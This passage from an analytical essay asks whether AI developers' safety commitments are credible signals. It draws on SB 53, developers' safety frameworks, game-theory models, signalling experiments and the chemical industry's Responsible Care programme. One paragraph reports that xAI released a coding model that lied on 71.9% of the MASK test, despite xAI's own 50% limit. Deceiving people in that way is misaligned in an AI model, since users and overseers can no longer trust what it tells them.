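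Asking for a stricter law is a weaker signal. On 21 August 2026 OpenAI urged California to require monitoring and better security while companies train and test their models, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, said such rules could protect OpenAI by burdening smaller competitors, though they may also be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI itself had warned California's governor in 2025 that large firms can absorb compliance costs more easily than young ones. It was already paying for much of this work after the break-in, so a law that made its rivals pay too might have cost it little.

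### Whether companies promise less

If a company can be punished for breaking a promise, it may respond by promising less. Anthropic may be the clearest example. It supported SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes. Gallagher says the framework defines risk tiers without tying them to binding safeguards, while the more detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic also removed its promise to pause from the voluntary policy.

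This fits the theory that enforcement discourages promises, but there are other explanations. Anthropic has revised its voluntary policy repeatedly, and might reasonably want to keep experimenting without risking a lawsuit over every change. It also gave reasons unrelated to California for dropping the promise to pause. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had added exceptions for competitors' behaviour before SB 53 became law.

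OpenAI's documents partly contradict the theory. Its legal framework covers loss of control but its older framework doesn't, so on that risk OpenAI promised more in the enforceable document. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI didn't do what it had promised.

Keeping a voluntary safety policy separate from the framework required by SB 53 may not protect a company completely. The law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the state might argue that the voluntary policy is also a framework. The law's ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, including statements outside its framework.

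Broken promises are easiest to detect when the promises are precise, with or without a law. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the rule didn't apply to coding models. A company that expects fines for breaking its promises has a reason to leave such numbers out of them.

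Penalties may also make a developer less willing to admit that a model is dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. That pressure increases if crossing a threshold triggers expensive duties that a court can enforce.

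### Letting developers choose whether to commit

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a law that punishes unsafe developers only if they had promised to be safe. In the model, two developers race for a large prize. Taking precautions costs money and slows a developer down. A developer that skips them moves 1.5 times as fast in the main example, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it gained.

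The right policy depends on the probability of disaster, *p*. If both developers rush, they win the prize 1.5 times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Rushing is better for the pair if

1.5(1 − *p*) > 1,

which means *p* is below about 33%. But each developer has a further reason to rush, because it can beat a careful rival to the whole prize. Rushing therefore tends to spread until the probability of disaster reaches about 78%. Between these two figures, the developers would do better if both were careful, but competition pushes them to rush.

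The researchers simulated 100 developers who tended to copy whichever strategy was doing well. Punishing everyone who rushed had two drawbacks. When punishment was effective and took few resources to impose, it also stopped rushing at low risk, where rushing was beneficial in the model. When punishment was less effective, many developers still rushed at intermediate risk.

The alternative lets developers choose whether to commit. A commitment takes effect only if both rivals agree, and a developer that rushes after agreeing is slowed down as punishment. At intermediate risk, the most successful signatories were careful with a rival that had also signed, punished it if it cheated, and rushed against a rival that refused, so a refuser couldn't take advantage of their caution. Most developers refused to sign and rushed openly when risk was low, and most were careful without signing when it was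 high. Results were similar when an outside institution punished cheaters, but weaker punishment worked less well at intermediate risk.

These results depend on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If a disaster could also kill members of the public, rushing might be harmful even when the chance of one was low, and letting developers opt out would look much less attractive. The model also assumes that breaches are discovered and that punishment slows the offender down, but a $1 million fine would barely slow a company with billions in revenue.

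A large developer can't opt out of SB 53, but it can write a weak framework, which comes close to refusing to commit. Rivals and customers can treat a weak framework as a refusal if they read the enforceable document and not just the more impressive, unenforceable one published alongside it.

### Rules that help developers commit

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study minimum safety standards instead of promises. They consider one company, the generalist, that builds a general-purpose model, and another, the specialist, that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Both companies can improve the model's safety, and they share the revenue.

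In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the product's final safety, and each company's cost rises with the square of what it contributes. Suppose the generalist adds *x* units of safety, the specialist adds *y*, and they split revenue of 2(*x* + *y*) equally. The generalist earns *x* + *y* − *x*² and the specialist earns *x* + *y* − *y*². These invented numbers produce the following results:

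| Rule | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist's product must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Generalist must add 0.6, and final product must reach 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The second rule makes the product less safe than no rule at all. The generalist knows that the specialist has to reach 0.9, so it stops spending on safety and leaves all the safety work to the specialist. The specialist accepts this because it still earns slightly more than it would by not taking part. In the paper's example with three specialists, regulating only the specialists made two of the three products less safe.

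Under the third rule, safety improves and both companies earn more. Without a rule, both do too little, because each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the extra revenue. Both would gain if both did more, but neither can rely on the other to do so. Laufer and colleagues describe the regulation as a commitment device because it lets each company count on the other's contribution. The rule doesn't reveal which company is careful, since both have to comply.

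The model assumes that a regulator can measure safety and enforce the standard, that safer products earn more, and that the generalist moves first. Moving first lets the generalist leave work for the specialist. Safer products may not earn more when the risks are catastrophic, because customers won't necessarily pay to prevent harm to other people.

SB 53 targets the companies that train large models, so it avoids the case where only specialists face a rule. But it sets no minimum level of safety. A developer can rely on its rivals only to follow rules they wrote themselves, so the law can't give the developer much confidence that they will do their share.

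Gallagher wants someone other than the companies to write the standards, as an independent board does for American accounting. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed that the government decide what outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, has argued that SB 53's flexibility is a strength because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards.

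## Evidence from experiments and from other industries

Costly signalling theory predicts how both senders and receivers behave, but these predictions are hard to test in real life because outsiders rarely learn a sender's true type. In an experiment, the researcher assigns the types and sets the cost of each signal. Most of the relevant experiments come from international relations, so their participants usually judge countries, not companies.

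### Receivers who miss good signals

Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, had people play a crisis game for money, once online and once in a laboratory. One player could threaten another either for free or at a cost of 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Quek chose the payoffs so that, in theory, only players with high resolve would pay to make a threat.

Senders behaved much as the theory predicts, and those with high resolve were far more likely to pay for a threat. But receivers backed down about as often after a free threat as after an expensive one. Free threats deterred a surprisingly high share of receivers, 51% online and 56% in the laboratory.

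*Rationalist Causes of War* (Quek 2013), a doctoral thesis that seems to describe the same games, reports a laboratory sample of 64 MIT students. A sample that small could miss a modest effect, though the online game produced the same result. In a third experiment in the thesis, people read about a military mobilisation, and its cost did not significantly affect whether they believed the threat.

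In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) tested whether honesty depends on how much a signal costs or on how much the cost differs between types of sender. They recruited 196 students in Budapest. In each round, a sender of good or bad quality chose between two symbols, and a receiver decided whether to give the sender a prize of 1,200 forints. Every sender wanted the prize, but the receiver earned money only by giving it to a good sender or refusing it to a bad one.

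| Extra cost of the stronger symbol | Honest signals | Receivers who followed the signal | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing for either type | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| 1,500 forints for both | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| 1,500 for bad senders, 200 for good ones | 71% | 66% | 58% |

Only the last arrangement did clearly better than guessing. The researchers also varied whether good senders paid 100 forints for the stronger symbol, used it for free or received 100 forints for using it. This made no significant difference, which supports Yoder's point that a credible signal needn't be costly to an honest sender.

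The last row also shows that a receiver who always followed the symbol would have been right 71% of the time, while the actual receivers were right 58% of the time. They fell short even though the experimenters had told them what each symbol cost and revealed the sender's type after every round.

Receivers can also make the opposite mistake of giving effort too much weight. Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, compared promises that took different amounts of effort to send. Receivers trusted the more laborious promises more often, but their senders were not significantly more trustworthy. When Bradley asked the receivers directly, they didn't say they expected the laborious promises to be more reliable, so the effort seems to have influenced them in some other way.

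In *Does Costly Signaling Matter?*, Potter and Gray (2008) persuaded a candidate in a real election to let them vary the campaign's materials. They found that costlier signals affected both turnout and how people voted. This is evidence that costly signals can persuade people outside a laboratory, but it doesn't show that those people are right to be persuaded.

### How much a signal costs, and when

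*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* reports a larger test with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person saw one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6. The average ratings were:

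| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 | Change from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | +0.85 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | +0.46 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | +0.35 (not significant) |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +1.84 |

For three of the four kinds, a small cost was no more convincing than none. Ratings fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. Quek connects this with Fearon's argument that small signals look weak. It may also explain the earlier games, in which the costly threat had a cost of only 2. That was enough to separate the types in theory, but receivers seem to respond to how large a cost looks instead of working out who would pay it. An AI developer that delays a model by a few days might therefore gain no more trust than one that only talks about safety.

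Quek concludes that only reducible costs improve credibility even when they are low, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A country that pays 10 and gets it back by keeping its word loses 10 only if it breaks its word, and the final payoffs are the same with a tied-hands signal. The two kinds of signal also got almost the same ratings at a cost of 2 (4.04 and 4.18) and at a cost of 10 (4.95 and 4.91). Their ratings differed mainly when the cost was zero and the signals were equivalent, which suggests that participants were reacting to the wording.

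A deposit could still be more convincing than a fine in practice. The survey told participants that X would pay the penalty, so they had no reason to doubt it. An AI developer's critics wouldn't know whether a regulator would sue and win, whereas a third party holding a deposit would already have the money.

The weak result for installment costs matters for commitments such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before using each new frontier model in research. Quek's explanation is that people discount costs a sender will incur later, and may also doubt that it will keep incurring them. Both reasons apply to the wait, since Anthropic can end it at any time.

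Quek's thesis also reports that people found a threat less credible when carrying it out would be expensive. By the same reasoning, they would doubt even a company's sincere promise to pause AI development for years. People also found a threat much less credible if the sender had recently done something that contradicted it. That experiment drew on events before the Korean War, when the United States withdrew its troops from South Korea and Secretary of State Dean Acheson left the country out of a public description of America's defence line. OpenAI's detailed safety report on GPT-4 may likewise have been less credible because it followed the hurried launch of ChatGPT.

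### What receivers already believe

Students and online volunteers may read signals differently from the officials who have to act on them. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and of the public. Both groups found threats more convincing when the sender tied its hands or sank costs. The politicians differed a lot among themselves, and their general views on foreign policy accounted for the differences, while their military and political experience did not.

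Prior views also affect how people respond to reassurance, which is closer to what AI developers attempt. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020), in *Price of Peace*, ran two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals of Iran's good intentions most influenced the people who needed reassurance least, and so pushed opinions further apart.

The researchers attribute this to motivated scepticism, a tendency to dismiss evidence that conflicts with what one already thinks. But opinions can move apart even when everyone reasons well. In the earlier example of noisy signals, a delay raised one outsider's confidence in a developer from 50% to 75% and a sceptic's from 10% to 25%. Both applied the same rule to the same evidence, yet the gap grew from 40 percentage points to 50. A developer has the same difficulty winning over its harshest critics whether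 they are biased or just start with low expectations.

People also believe hostile signals more readily than friendly ones. Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, surveyed a representative sample of the American public and found that people saw the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as real hostility, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. Some of this caution is sensible, since a hostile country has a reason to pretend to be friendly. But it means that a careful developer may need many reassuring acts to make up for one alarming one.

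### Who punishes a broken promise

*International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei, 2025) tested whether breaking a promise harms a country's reputation. In the experiment, 1,515 American adults read about a massive future military build-up by either China or Japan. Half also read that this broke the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. Since everyone read about a build-up, any difference between the groups came from the broken promise.

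People who learned of China's broken promise were less willing to believe its future commitments, by 0.40 points on a four-point scale. The share who thought they would probably believe China fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the average fell only from 3.07 to 2.91, and the drop of five percentage points in the share who thought they would probably believe it was not statistically significant.

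The damage was mostly limited to belief. Takei also asked whether people supported the country's new policy, trusted its government and citizens, and wanted to work with its government. Only three of the eight comparisons on these questions showed a significant loss, and none of the three was about working with the government. Anthropic's experience looks similar. After it withdrew its promise to pause, it lost trust but is not known to have lost any customers.

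The results on rivals and allies are harder to apply. If people forgive their friends more easily, we would expect safety advocates to have been gentler with Anthropic than with companies they already distrusted. But some were harsher, perhaps because they had relied on Anthropic's promise. By contrast, few of Takei's participants are likely to have known about Japan's commitment beforehand, let alone chosen a job because of it.

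These experiments measure a country's reputation abroad. Evidence is mixed on whether voters punish their own leaders for breaking a promise of peace. Takei cites two experiments in which voters did and a later replication Takei co-wrote in which they didn't.

Receivers also have to expect the punishment. Historians have found little sign that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev considered how American voters would punish Kennedy for backing down over Cuba. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 American adults to imagine a foreign leader in a dispute over a US military base. Some read that the leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, while others read that the leader made no threat and did nothing. Participants who read about the empty threat were 28.6 percentage points less likely to think that the leader's own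 people approved.

The drop was about as large for a dictator (30.0 points) as for an elected leader (27.1). Takei and colleagues infer that both can tie their hands. But it is unclear what participants thought the public could do about a dictator. They may have assumed only that people dislike leaders who don't follow through. Outsiders could make the same assumption about AI companies and overestimate how much a broken promise would hurt a company whose customers and investors don't care.

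*Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), an article on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, makes a related criticism of the whole method. People generally dislike inconsistent politicians, so they disapprove when a survey describes one, whatever the subject. Outside a survey, voters may not notice the inconsistency or may care more about something else.

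In real cases, by contrast, leaders who expect severe punishment avoid making promises they might break, so researchers mostly see broken promises that carried little punishment. Anthropic's share sale after it withdrew its promise may be an example. The sale doesn't show how much a company with less loyal customers would have lost, and such a company might never have made the promise.

### Responsible Care and the problem of cover

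Other industries offer evidence about real companies over many years. The best-known case is Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that American chemical manufacturers adopted in 1988, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main trade association made participation a condition of membership, but at first it did not require outside audits or expel members that fell short.

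Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared members' toxic emissions with non-members', using the figures that federal law makes factories report and allowing for size and type of business. Members tended to be dirtier for their line of business, and after the programme began they improved more slowly than non-members. This is strong evidence that membership wasn't a sign of good performance. It doesn't prove that joining slowed members down, because companies that chose to join may have differed in other ways.

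A weak programme can attract poor performers because they have the most to hide. Suppose a clean company gains 4 from the reputation membership brings, while a dirty company gains 8 because regulators and neighbours already suspect it. Joining costs 3. Bringing a dirty plant up to the programme's standard would cost another 9, but the clean company already meets it.

| Programme | Clean company's gain from joining | Dirty company's gain from joining |
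|---|---|---|
| No audits, and outsiders trust all members | 1 | 5 |
| No audits, and outsiders trust members half as much | −1 | 1 |
| Audits and expulsion, and outsiders trust all members | 1 | −4 |

Without audits, the clean company and the dirty one both join at first. Once outsiders notice that both kinds of company carry the badge and trust it less, the clean company leaves and the dirty one stays. Economists call this adverse selection. Audits backed by expulsion reverse it, because the dirty company must either clean up or lose the badge.

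Later research broadly supports this account. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' programmes in 2003 and found that dirtier companies tended to join where sanctions were weak, but not where the association was prepared to expel members. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that requires outside audits, and found in 2005 that certified factories cut their emissions faster than others. These programmes also differed in ways other than their audits and sanctions, so the differences in results may have other causes. The chemical association later made outside certification compulsory.

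Responsible Care also had some success. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants had fewer accidents than comparable plants, although they released more toxic pollution. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own property, while pollution mostly harms other people. AI developers may likewise keep promises to protect their model weights more reliably than promises to prevent harm to the public, because theft of the weights would hurt their own business.

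The White House pledges of 2023 had the same weaknesses as the early Responsible Care programme. But OpenAI and Google are too well known to hide as a chemical company could among well over a hundred members that most people had never heard of. Lesser-known signatories probably find it easier to hide, because few people examine their records.

### A few famous companies and few second chances

King and Lenox compared thousands of factories, but there are too few frontier AI developers for that method. With so few, a safety programme could look successful by chance. If six of twelve developers joined and three of the twelve later had serious accidents, there would be a 9% chance that all three were non-members even if membership made no difference. Researchers also have no AI equivalent of the federal pollution records, which covered both members and non-members. The incident reports that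 California now requires fill only part of that gap.

Because there are few AI developers, receivers can also study each one for years instead of judging an anonymous player from one symbol. Many of these receivers are specialists, who should be better than students at judging what a delay costs a developer. Their expertise may help less than expected, however. In the Knesset study, experience didn't explain how politicians read signals, and AI specialists have strong prior views too.

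Experimenters also make costs unrealistically clear. Participants in the Budapest game could see on their screens what each symbol cost, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can say with much confidence what its delays cost. Receivers who missed good signals when they could see the costs may do worse when they have to guess them.

The stakes in an experiment stay fixed as well. A Budapest student who learned in the third round that the stronger symbol was reliable could still rely on it in the twentieth. Evidence about a developer's type, however, goes out of date when the rewards for opportunism grow. What an outsider learned in 2023 about Anthropic, then a small start-up with little revenue, is less informative about the large public company it has become. The laboratory results provide little evidence about how quickly receivers adjust to such changes.

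Reputation works best when the same people deal with each other repeatedly and soon find out who cheated. The Budapest players found out within minutes, and chemical companies' emissions figures appeared every year. A careless AI developer could go years without a disaster, and its record would look much like that of a careful developer. Patell and Guest point out that countries usually hold each other to their promises through repeated dealings, which assumes that the injured side will have a later chance to respond. It might never get that chance if a developer's broken promise led to a catastrophe or gave the developer lasting power over its rivals.
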